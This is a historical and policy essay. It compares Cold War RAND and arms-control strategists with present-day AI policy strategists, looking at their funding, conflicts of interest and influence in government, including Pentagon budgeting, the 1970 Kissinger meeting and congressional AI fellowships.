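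In 1962, when Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants, Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein in RAND. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, told him that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it immediately. Zuckert's deputy gave way, complaining of "a gun at our head." The Air Force had come to depend on RAND and could not quickly replace it, which gave RAND a hold over its funder that few research institutes have.

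RAND was more vulnerable to Congress. In 1958 it published *Strategic Surrender*, in which Paul Kecskemeti, the social scientist who had defended free-form war games, examined how defeated countries had surrendered. Senators who wanted to be president, such as Stuart Symington, used the book to accuse the Eisenhower administration of weakness. The Senate then voted 88 to 2 to forbid the use of federal money to study an American surrender. Anyone working out how to end a nuclear war before it destroys both countries has to consider what terms the losing side might accept, and the loser might be the United States. The Senate objected to the subject, regardless of what Kecskemeti had concluded. RAND's managers became more cautious about what they published.

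Finding other clients made RAND less dependent on one powerful sponsor, but it also exposed RAND to several new groups that could hurt it. Each client expected something different, which made RAND's work harder to schedule and more expensive to administer. When RAND studied the New York police for the city's mayor, it found that fewer than 5 percent of the cases in which officers were charged with a crime or with abusing a citizen led to more than a reprimand. The findings leaked, and RAND backed down from its proposed reforms under pressure from the police unions.

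These disputes were about which weapons to buy or how a department should behave. Friedman noticed in 1963 that RAND's researchers rarely questioned the Air Force's view of the Cold War. Historians of physics have argued over a similar problem. Paul Forman claimed in 1985 that military money had changed the content of American research on quantum electronics. Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles, reviewing a later book that extended his argument, replied that nobody had shown what path the science would have taken otherwise, and that the money may simply have paid for more of what scientists already wanted to do. The same reply could be made about RAND, since most of its recruits probably shared the Air Force's view of the Cold War before they were hired, but it is just as hard to test there.

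### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

Wilson (2025), a historian of science at Harvard, argues in *Strange Stability* that many of the scientists who advised presidents on arms control had close ties to weapons contractors and military laboratories, although the public regarded these advisers as a check on the military. He calls them "R&D elites."

Wilson summarized the argument in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*. He argues that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of strategic stability. They then applied the theory flexibly, often to justify policies they already preferred, and they always favored more research to make better weapons. They dismissed disarmament because nobody could verify it and because the first country to rearm would have a big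 advantage. Wilson points out that this conclusion suited the institutions that employed them. He doesn't claim they were all cynical, and says some served the military-industrial complex without realizing it.

Wilson is right about the order of events. Both Brodie and Wohlstetter's team wrote about protecting the retaliatory force years before Schelling's paper on stability. But people often do something sensible before anyone has a theory of it, so we can't infer a motive from the order.

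The related idea of deterrence was also flexible. In an extract from the book, Wilson shows that Senator Brien McMahon used it in 1951 to demand thousands of cheap atomic weapons. Two years later Gordon Dean, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, used it to ask how much more hundreds of thousands of bombs would deter than a few thousand. An idea that supports both conclusions is easy to abuse, though Dean's question shows that it could also support restraint.

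Wilson's claim about money depends on what particular advisers did, and the best-known example is the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. Bethe had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bomb, and Garwin had designed the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. In March 1968 they published an article in *Scientific American* against Sentinel, a planned system of interceptors to shoot down enemy missiles. The article made them famous as insiders who had spoken out. Wilson wrote in January 2026 that they had been helping to develop missile defense all along, and that their first draft was much more favorable to it, but the magazine's editors pressed them for changes.

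Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, checked this account against some of the documents. Barton Bernstein has written on nuclear history for decades, and several of his objections are serious:

- In 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote that there "may be" valid arguments for one step on an earlier interceptor, Nike-Zeus. Wilson reported that there were.
- Wilson wrote that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defense that year. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have endorsed a cut of $63 million.
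- A panel of advisers wrote in 1965 that deploying missile defenses might be to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States. Wilson's article left this out.
- In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator against Safeguard, Sentinel's successor, and told them that he had contributed to the concepts behind it. He could hardly have been hiding his role.
- Bernstein knows of no firm evidence that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside weapons contractor after 1952.

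Wilson admitted that it was hard to say why the two men accepted the magazine's changes, but suggested that they "seem to have calculated" how to oppose the Pentagon publicly while remaining insiders. Bernstein rightly calls this a leap. He also notes that the government has since closed Bethe's papers to researchers, so nobody can check six of Wilson's documents unless Wilson publishes his copies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article list *Hans Bethe* includes three more replies, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, Herbert Lin and Garwin's son Tom. Von Hippel had worked with Bethe and Garwin, so Bernstein is the more detached critic.

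Bernstein's evidence weakens the charge of deceit more than it weakens Wilson's larger argument. He suggests that the 1968 article left room for a light defense, perhaps of missile sites, and that the 1965 panel compromised, doubting the wisdom of deployment but approving more design and research. If so, Bethe and Garwin were consistent, but they also opposed building a weapon while supporting further work on it, as Wilson says the whole group did. That leaves the question of whether they took this position because it paid them or because they thought it was right. Bernstein complains that Wilson assumes, without showing it, that Bethe did so for the money.

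The favorable reviews don't help much with this question. The *Publishers Weekly* review of *Strange Stability* (2025) calls the book a sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology, but it is only one paragraph long and summarizes the argument without checking it.

Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, had given a much kinder account of the same people in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. He described them as an "epistemic community," a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what should be done about it. Since nobody had fought a nuclear war, their ideas had to come from theory. Officials in the Kennedy administration adopted some of the ideas, and American scientists and negotiators then explained them to the Soviets, who had at first seen nothing wrong with defending themselves against missiles. Adler traces the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses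 largely to this process. He was interested in how ideas spread, and said much less than Wilson about who funded the experts.

The treaty fits both explanations. It restricted deployment but let both countries continue research on interceptors, which suited advisers who wanted to prevent war as well as those who wanted to keep their laboratories busy. A better test is a proposal that would have made war less likely but cut weapons research, and a ban on nuclear tests comes close. Bethe campaigned for one, although it would have hurt the laboratories he advised. Schelling's argument against highly accurate missiles was also an argument against a large research program. But the ban that governments signed in 1963 allowed underground tests, and the laboratories continued them for almost thirty years. Wilson's theory explains the policies that governments adopted better than it explains the advisers'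 opinions.

### Forty-five think tanks

Wilson had to reconstruct his subjects' finances from old letters, but Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who study nuclear policy in Paris, could ask living analysts about theirs. For their 2022 study, *No such thing as a free donation?*, they looked up the funders of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and security, and interviewed analysts and the grant managers who pay them. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, their summary of the study, reports that all 45 think tanks acknowledged money from companies that work on nuclear weapons, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both.

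The interviews suggested that money influences analysis through both censorship and self-censorship. Censorship was rare, but one funder had a project canceled, and a think tank went bankrupt after a government under American nuclear protection withdrew its money. A former employee was sure the reason was the institute's critical work on deterrence. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* repeats some of the examples of censorship. Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare funders away.

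Egeland and Pelopidas consider the third route, which they call perspective filtering, the most important. Funders choose whom to support, so an analyst can be sincere and still owe his job to his opinions. Suppose 100 people want to work on nuclear policy, and 30 of them favor deep cuts. Funders support 60 percent of the other 70, which is 42 people, and 20 percent of the 30, which is six. The critics' share of the profession falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, although nobody has changed his mind or suppressed anything. RAND's defenders usually point to Polaris and the B-70, which show that the Air Force didn't dictate conclusions, but not that a critic of deterrence had much chance of working at RAND.

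The study can't measure how strong this filter is, because every think tank in the sample took the money and there is no group without it to compare. Most don't disclose the size of donations, and some received only a small part of their budget from these sources. The study also defines an interested government broadly. Every NATO member accepts nuclear deterrence as part of the alliance's strategy, so a grant from Norway for work on disarmament would presumably count. The analysts may also favor modest changes for reasons unrelated to funding. As Pelopidas told the Quincy Institute panel, Russia and the United States dismantled about 80 percent of their arsenals within roughly a decade, but that was as the Cold War was ending.

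The interviews are still better evidence than the list of donors, because analysts have little reason to invent stories about their own timidity. One grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems said he or she was "not that interested in the research" and wanted to improve the company's brand and make grantees think twice before criticizing it.

The two authors say they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, but Responsible Statecraft quotes their study advising scholars to treat institutes with large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. The milder view fits the evidence better. Under the stricter one, scholars would have treated RAND as a public relations operation when it produced the basing study.

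Defense companies provide a small part of this funding in the United States. The Quincy Institute, which wants a less military foreign policy, found that over five years the leading American foreign policy think tanks received $35 million from defense companies, $110 million from foreign governments, and $1.5 billion from the American government, mostly the Pentagon. The companies provided about 2 percent of this total and the American government 91 percent.

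### Who pays AI strategists

Private donors have a much larger role in AI strategy. The most important is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million in 2019 to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It has also funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, so one donor may help pay for the career guide a newcomer reads, the introductory course they take and the fellowship they complete.

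Nobody publishes complete accounts for the field, so any figure for Open Philanthropy's share of the funding is an estimate. Using public grant records, Stephen McAleese estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, more than any other philanthropic funder. His total includes technical research, which strategists don't do. Counting the companies' own safety teams would make the share smaller, and counting only independent institutes that train strategists would probably make it larger.

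| Who pays | Example | Interest in the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $55 million for the Georgetown center, 2019 | Its main donor invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI | Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion promised in 2025 for health and for making society resilient to AI | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
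| Frontier AI companies | More than $10 million, with some foundations, for a joint AI Safety Fund, 2023 | They sell the products that new rules would govern |
| British government | £100 million in 2023 for what became the AI Security Institute | Wants safe AI and also a large AI industry |

Little of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is likely to reach strategists, but even a small fraction of it would exceed everything else in the table. Government funding is not fully separate from company funding. In 2025 the British institute announced a £15 million research program on making AI systems behave as intended, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the contributors.

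Anthropic's staff may soon matter more than any of these donors. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Many early employees had ties to Effective Altruism, so some of this money will probably go to AI safety. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*), so its shares should become much easier to turn into grants. Every $10 billion put into foundations would provide $500 million a year at a 5 percent payout, more than ten times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

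A foundation that holds these shares has an interest in Anthropic's success. Suppose it owns $1 billion in shares, and one of its grantees recommends a law that would cut the share price by 20 percent. If Congress passes the law, the foundation has $200 million less to give away, perhaps to that same grantee. Moskovitz reportedly moved his own stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that he wouldn't profit personally. This removes the private gain, but the nonprofit still has more to spend when the price rises. Selling the shares would remove that interest too. The Ford Foundation faced the same choice because its wealth was in Ford Motor Company shares, which it began selling to the public in 1956.

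### Criticisms and replies

Writing in *Politico* in 2023, the reporter Brendan Bordelon raised the question of concentration. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. In December he reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was then also one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board. He resigned as a trustee that month to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work.

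Personal ties have added to the suspicion. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company himself in 2025. That October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would favor it, and Dario Amodei rejected the charge. The accusation needs evidence that the proposed rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Readers have added reason to ask for it because Sacks was a technology investor and the companies he defended would gain from lighter rules.

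Open Philanthropy replied mainly by asking other donors to enter the field, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2024). It also changed its name, partly because it was taking on money from donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar, promised $500 million for Humanity AI, a program more concerned with AI's effects on work, democracy and culture. Grantees can add that a fellow in a congressional office answers to the member of Congress. This is true, but it answers the charge of censorship, and Bordelon's reporting fits perspective filtering better, because a fellowship program decides who applies for the office's attention in the first place.

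Dependence on one donor also means that funding can disappear suddenly. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had paid for, became one of the field's biggest funders and then collapsed with his company within a year. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation decided to stop paying for several kinds of work, partly because they took up time and caused reputational trouble. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, lost its main funder and had to ask its readers for money. Researchers who have watched a colleague lose most of his budget can work out for themselves which projects are risky, and that is how Egeland and Pelopidas's analysts described self-censorship. Neither event, however, is evidence that a donor changed anyone's conclusions.

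Company money has produced clearer problems. In December 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that strategists often use for data on AI progress, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's difficult new mathematics test. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions hadn't known. OpenAI also had access to most of the questions. One of its leaders admitted that Epoch should have insisted on the right to disclose the funding. Companies restrict their own staff more tightly. Miles Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because of limits on what he could publish.

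### Matias's comparison

Nathan Matias, who studies the social effects of technology and campaigns for research independent of the industry, applied Wilson's book to AI in a blog post in August 2026. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, compares "stability" with "safety" and "alignment," words that insiders can define to suit themselves and then use to steer policy. He also likens the arms controllers to technologists who say the only protection against a dangerous technology is more research and development on it. The closest match is Anthropic's founding argument that careful developers should be at the frontier because otherwise only careless ones will be. In both that argument and the doctrine Wilson attributes to the arms controllers, the dangerous research is part of the remedy.

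Matias goes further and wonders whether well-funded luminaries who warn of catastrophe want to recreate the military-industrial complex and its job security. This is less convincing. Wilson's scientists always asked for more research, but many of the people who warn about AI want less AI research, or slower research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the risks, and he needs no job security. The suspicion fits better where a warning comes with a request for money or a role in government. Even there, the request doesn't show that the warning is false, since someone who expected a catastrophe would ask for the same things.

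He also warns against experts who direct attention to speculative harms and away from visible ones. He takes part of this from Commander Michael Axel's review of Wilson's book for the U.S. Naval Institute. Axel argued that physicists became so influential because nuclear weapons are rarely used, which left officials dependent on experts' forecasts. Nuclear war was a speculative harm throughout the Cold War, and ignoring it would have been foolish. But officials have more reason to ask who paid for a forecast when they can't check it against events.

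Matias applies that question to himself. He says his case for independent evaluation of AI is partly a financial argument, because he wants people in government, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to have stable jobs checking whether AI is safe. An endowment is one way to pay them. He also mentions the testing of medicines, cars and food as a model. In the United States, drug companies pay fees that cover a large part of the cost of reviewing new drugs, but Congress sets the terms, and a company can't withdraw its fee if it dislikes the reviewer's conclusion.

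## How much influence the strategists had in government

For most of the 1950s, RAND's strategists had little influence on the White House. President Eisenhower disliked abstract theory, according to a review in Origins of the historian Bruce Kuklick's book *Blind Oracles*. The Air Force generally ignored RAND's advice unless it justified a bigger budget. The strategists' chance came in January 1961, when Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company with no national security experience, became Kennedy's secretary of defense.

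### Who went to the Pentagon

Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics department since 1948, became comptroller, in charge of the defense budget. Alain Enthoven worked for him and later became assistant secretary for systems analysis. Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the basing study with three others, joined the office of international security affairs, where Daniel Ellsberg also worked. William Kaufmann wrote speeches for McNamara while keeping his positions at RAND and MIT. Li counts him among the first civilian strategists to gain significant influence over Pentagon decisions. The press called the newcomers the "whiz kids".

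Hitch's job gave the analysts more power than seats on an advisory panel would have. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, an official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, explains that officers planned in terms of missions and weapons, while civilians budgeted by categories such as personnel, procurement and construction. McNamara couldn't see what a mission cost, so he couldn't compare two ways of carrying it out. Hitch kept the old categories but added a step called programming between planning and budgeting. His staff grouped weapons that served the same purpose and estimated what each would cost over several years, including maintenance and training.

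The analysts also wrote Draft Presidential Memorandums, which compared alternative forces and gave the calculations behind McNamara's choice. They wrote three in 1961 and were producing 16 a year by 1968. The analysts gained this role partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, couldn't agree with one another. McNamara gave the chiefs the first chance to shape the nuclear program, but in August 1961 they sent him a paper in which they disagreed about the right number of every major weapon. He asked them to reconsider, and they sent back the same disagreements. In late September he circulated a memorandum by Hitch's analysts instead.

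General LeMay worried that the new system would replace "mature military judgment". Enthoven later argued that civilians could ask harder questions because they came "without a predetermined position to sell". But some of them had argued for years at RAND for policies they were now assessing. By 1963 the chiefs had adopted the analysts' methods in their own plan, but the civilians still thought its calculations disguised each service's interests.

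McNamara's influence peaked between 1963 and 1965. By the end of 1968 he had left and the military services were regaining some control, but later secretaries kept the framework of his budget system.

### Flexible response and the war plans

The strategists also wanted the United States to be able to answer an attack with something less than an all-out nuclear strike, a policy called flexible response. In October 1961 Kennedy set out what to do if the Soviets blocked access to West Berlin. The United States would first send a platoon up the road and have fighters escort transport aircraft. It would then attack with divisions, then make selective nuclear strikes to show resolve, and only then fight a general nuclear war. The Army grew from 11 combat-ready divisions to 16 that year.

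But budgets changed less than strategy. In fiscal year 1964 the Air Force still received the most money, $19.4 billion, and the Army the least, $12.5 billion. Some of the new thinking was also poorly supported. A draft policy from McNamara's office set the threshold for using nuclear weapons in a "local war" at 300,000 to 350,000 troops. The National Security Council staff asked why that was the right number, and Kennedy never approved the policy.

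McNamara called the inflexibility of the first joint nuclear war plan "perhaps our most fundamental weakness". According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the Joint Chiefs estimated that carrying it out in full would kill 108 million in the Soviet Union, about half the population, and 104 million in China. Using only the forces on alert would kill about 80 million Soviets. Kaysen (1961), an economist on the White House staff, pointed out during the Berlin crisis that the plan assumed the Soviets had attacked first, and that it was aimed at a single mix of bases and cities. With an hour's warning it would launch nearly 900 bombers and missiles carrying almost 1,500 weapons, and after 28 hours the total would be about 3,400 weapons.

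Kaufmann and other RAND analysts were behind the "no-cities" strategy that McNamara announced to NATO in 1962. They wanted the United States to hold back enough weapons to threaten the cities it had spared, to give Soviet leaders a reason to stop. The war plan revised that year had three tasks, with five options for each, and a way to withhold particular attacks. According to Burr, McNamara did not push for another systematic revision, although the overkill remained. McNamara said years later that he could have cut back the options himself in a crisis. The limited war the strategists had described would therefore have depended on a defense secretary improvising in an emergency.

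### Who deserves credit

Kuklick (2007) argues in *Blind Oracles* that the people with the most influence on strategy, such as Henry Kissinger, understood politics and power. He says other brilliant thinkers often had little influence and at best justified policies that officials had adopted for political reasons. For example, he argues that Kennedy's advisers credited their own advice for the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis, although the Soviets had been bluffing, and then applied the same gradual pressure in Vietnam. He still wants governments to employ experts, because the alternative is to leave decisions to "habit, authority, or chance".

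Vietnam fits badly with Kuklick's thesis that theorists supplied excuses for policy. If a theory of gradual pressure shaped the bombing, theorists did more than that. Kuklick could answer that Johnson went slowly for a political reason, his fear of China, but then the theorists deserve less of the blame for Vietnam.

Fred Kaplan gives the strategists more credit. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* he traces the no-cities idea from RAND to Kaufmann's briefing of McNamara early in 1961, and then to the NATO speech, which Kaufmann drafted. That is direct evidence that a strategist changed what a secretary of defense said. McNamara adopted the idea because it persuaded him, but Kaplan also describes his retreat from it. The Air Force used it to ask for more missiles, because a force meant to destroy Soviet weapons has to grow whenever the Soviets build more of them. McNamara stopped using it as a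 guide to force size when it became expensive.

Some of the evidence about the strategists' influence comes from people with a stake in it. Kaufmann helped write McNamara's strategy before publishing *The McNamara Strategy* in 1964. *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy* (Brodie, 1965) is by another RAND strategist, who recalled Pentagon friends describing McNamara as a phenomenon.

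Goddard, Eden and colleagues (2018), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 17*, review Ron Robin's *The Cold World They Made*, a book on Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter. They agree that the Wohlstetters mattered but question how directly the couple changed American strategy. Colleen Larkin, then a doctoral student, thought officials had moved toward flexible response because they worried about the old policy of massive retaliation, not because of Albert's theories.

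The political scientist Robert Jervis, who knew most of the people in the book, thought the strategists' influence varied by audience. Albert Wohlstetter's side won in the White House, because every president from Kennedy on wanted several nuclear options. The armed forces never accepted that anyone could control a nuclear war, because they expected communications to fail once bombs started landing. The generals avoided quarreling with Wohlstetter openly, partly because he kept lobbying for bigger budgets and more weapons. His warnings of a surprise attack had less effect than he wanted, because American leaders had secret intelligence that the Soviets weren't prepared to launch one. Neither he nor Roberta Wohlstetter could see that intelligence.

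Jervis also gives the best evidence of the strategists' influence. He found the National Security Council's debates of the 1950s "remarkably confused" to a modern reader. Council members did not distinguish the fear that the Soviets could disarm America from the fear that America was losing its ability to disarm the Soviets. Later officials had the terms first-strike and second-strike capability to separate these fears. In his reply, Robin did not defend the claim of direct influence and wrote mostly about his conclusion that the Wohlstetters had worried more about the resilience of American society than about a Soviet attack.

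### Missiles, bombers and the number 1,000

A decision can help settle the dispute over the analysts' influence if their advice conflicted with political convenience, as it did over the size of the nuclear force in 1961. Hitch's analysts estimated how many weapons would survive a Soviet attack, work properly and get through the defenses, using optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions. They found that the services' larger programs would cost another $10 billion and destroy very little more. For the price of 45 more B-52 bombers, the country could buy 250 Minuteman missiles in protected silos, or six Polaris submarines carrying a total of 96 missiles. The analysts judged missiles better against most targets, including all the most important ones.

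The Air Force wanted more bombers, and Congress pressed Kennedy to spend money it had voted for the B-70. McNamara nevertheless held the force at 630 B-52s and cut the B-70 program to a prototype. He even had an official inspect the factory every three months to make sure the Air Force didn't start preparing for full production. Kuklick's thesis would lead us to expect more bombers. But Eisenhower had also cut back the B-70 in 1959, without the help of whiz kids, so people other than the analysts could have reached this conclusion.

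Politics had more to do with the number of missiles. McNamara eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In *The Best and the Brightest*, the journalist David Halberstam reports that White House advisers told Kennedy that about 450 would do as well as the 950 McNamara was then requesting. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress.

In December 1963 McNamara set a standard that justified ending the missile buildup. American forces had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and then destroy 30 percent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry and 150 cities. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith later published figures behind this standard in *How Much Is Enough?* The arrival of 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 percent of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise these figures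 to only 39 and 77 percent. The calculation was useful to McNamara when he wanted to refuse requests for more missiles. But he adopted the standard two years after the debate over 450 and 950 missiles, so it can't explain why he bought more than the advisers thought necessary.

The analysts therefore had a large say in the choice between missiles and bombers and gave McNamara a way to refuse more of either, but the total depended on what Congress would accept. Analysts outside RAND could have a similar effect. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer in McNamara's Pentagon who wrote *Thinking About America's Defense*, calculated that the Soviets could overcome American measures to limit the damage of an attack for much less than those measures would cost. His calculation strengthened McNamara's case against buying the measures.

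### Schelling's lunch with Kissinger

High office didn't guarantee influence. According to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of the veteran official Paul Nitze, he became deputy secretary of defense but never joined the inner circle of Kennedy or Johnson. Friendship with a president's adviser didn't guarantee influence either. On May 8, 1970, eight days after President Nixon announced the invasion of Cambodia, Thomas Schelling led about a dozen Harvard colleagues to Washington to see his friend Kissinger, who was on leave from Harvard as Nixon's national security adviser.

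The visitors' experience in government made them unusually well qualified to be heard. According to *Twelve Professors Visit Washington*, Kinsley's report for Harvard's student newspaper, George Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's science adviser, Richard Neustadt had worked for President Truman, and Francis Bator had held part of Kissinger's portfolio under Johnson. They had always preferred to advise in private, but Bator now said, "The inside game is over as far as we're concerned." They announced the trip and asked senators to restrict the president's power to make war.

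Kinsley's *I think we have a very unhappy colleague-on-leave tonight* describes the hour and a half with Kissinger. Schelling told Kissinger they had come only so that Kissinger could tell the president that the invasion was a disastrous decision, even on its own terms. Schelling said that either Nixon hadn't understood he was invading another country or he had, and they didn't know which was scarier. Bator argued that commanders in the field could push a president into almost anything by telling him that American soldiers would die if he refused.

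Kissinger replied that he understood their concern, that he could explain the decision to their satisfaction off the record, and that the president was keeping to his timetable for withdrawal. They refused to go off the record. Schelling said afterwards that the meeting had gone better than he could have hoped, but that he didn't know whether it had made any difference.

Schelling had hoped that Nixon would hear about the meeting, and he did, though not in the way Schelling intended. Three days later the FBI (1970) sent the president a letter marked top secret and based on "extremely sensitive sources". It reported a conversation in which Neustadt said that Kissinger hadn't defended himself and had told the group they would feel better next year. This agrees with what the chemist Konrad Bloch, one of the group, told Kinsley.

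Nothing suggests that the visit changed Nixon's policy. American ground troops left Cambodia by the end of June, but the administration had promised this before the professors arrived. The United States kept fighting in Vietnam until 1973. According to The Harvard Crimson's *White House Whiz Kid*, Schelling did not speak to Kissinger again until the Carter administration.

The professors' 1970 visit to Kissinger is a harsh test of influence, because they came publicly, after the decision, and wouldn't let him explain himself in confidence. Still, Schelling knew as much about threats and bargaining as anyone alive, he was criticizing a military threat, and Kissinger was an old friend with daily access to the president. The whiz kids had less government experience in 1961 than the professors had in 1970, but their secretary of defense wanted their advice before he decided.

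### How AI strategists enter government

In Britain, AI strategists can join the AI Security Institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave her something like Kaufmann's access to McNamara. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Both test models mainly by agreement with the companies.

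Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Before the appointment, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the institute's parent agency had threatened to resign over it because of his ties to Effective Altruism.

Many others enter through fellowships in which a nonprofit trains specialists and helps place them in government offices. In *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress announced its 16th cohort, 15 fellows for the House and Senate in 2026. Their subjects include AI, export controls, cybersecurity and energy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, arranges placements of one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

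Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found in its evaluation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. This shows that Horizon starts careers, but not that its fellows have changed any policy. Horizon also chooses people who want such careers, so many might have pursued them anyway.

### The dispute over the fellows

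Critics in *Politico*'s 2023 report on Horizon's funding feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain AI companies sooner. The Washington Examiner also reported on the fellows in late 2025, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By then Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments.

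The new allegation concerned limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another as researching them at the agency that runs them. Both received offers to stay in government. Republican senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow helped shape the bill.

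Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the host office in charge of a fellow's work. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows are skeptical of Effective Altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

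The evidence about Banks is weaker than it looks, for the same reason that Larkin doubted Albert Wohlstetter's influence. A senator who already wants to restrict sales to China may choose a fellow who can help him do it. The fellow then supplies reasons and drafting for a decision the senator has already made, much as Kuklick describes. To show more influence, a reporter would need to find an office that changed its position after a fellow arrived. Congress also left the bill out of the final defense act that December. But Stretton's objection doesn't depend on the bill, because a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it.

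In September 2026 the argument widened from the fellows to the whole effective altruism movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by Trump officials against the movement. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI's harms. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

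Shared donors are easy to document, but they don't prove coordination, because people who read the same arguments and take money from the same foundation can reach the same conclusion without a plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned about the pace of AI that September, and he has little reason to follow effective altruists, since two of the board members who voted to fire him in 2023 had ties to the movement. Critics of the officials' campaign called it a way to discredit public worry before it leads to laws. The campaign doesn't seem to have reduced that worry, as Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

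The same administration has started asking for analysis of AI risk. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting that October. It commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and assigned Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. Many of the people who have studied these subjects longest have some connection to the movement he called dangerous.

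### The jobs that new laws would create

Three proposals before Congress would give AI strategists a position closer to Hitch's. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would probably need fewer people to write and enforce rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

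These jobs would require people who can judge a company's tests, and the fellowships supply few of them. Suppose a new regulator needed 150 such specialists when most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect, 18 months after passage. Even if every TechCongress fellow took one of the jobs, filling them would take ten cohorts of 15, and the program has taken about ten years to reach its 16th cohort. The regulator would have to hire most of its first staff elsewhere, and the largest group of people with the right experience works for the companies it would regulate.

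## How the second generation was trained

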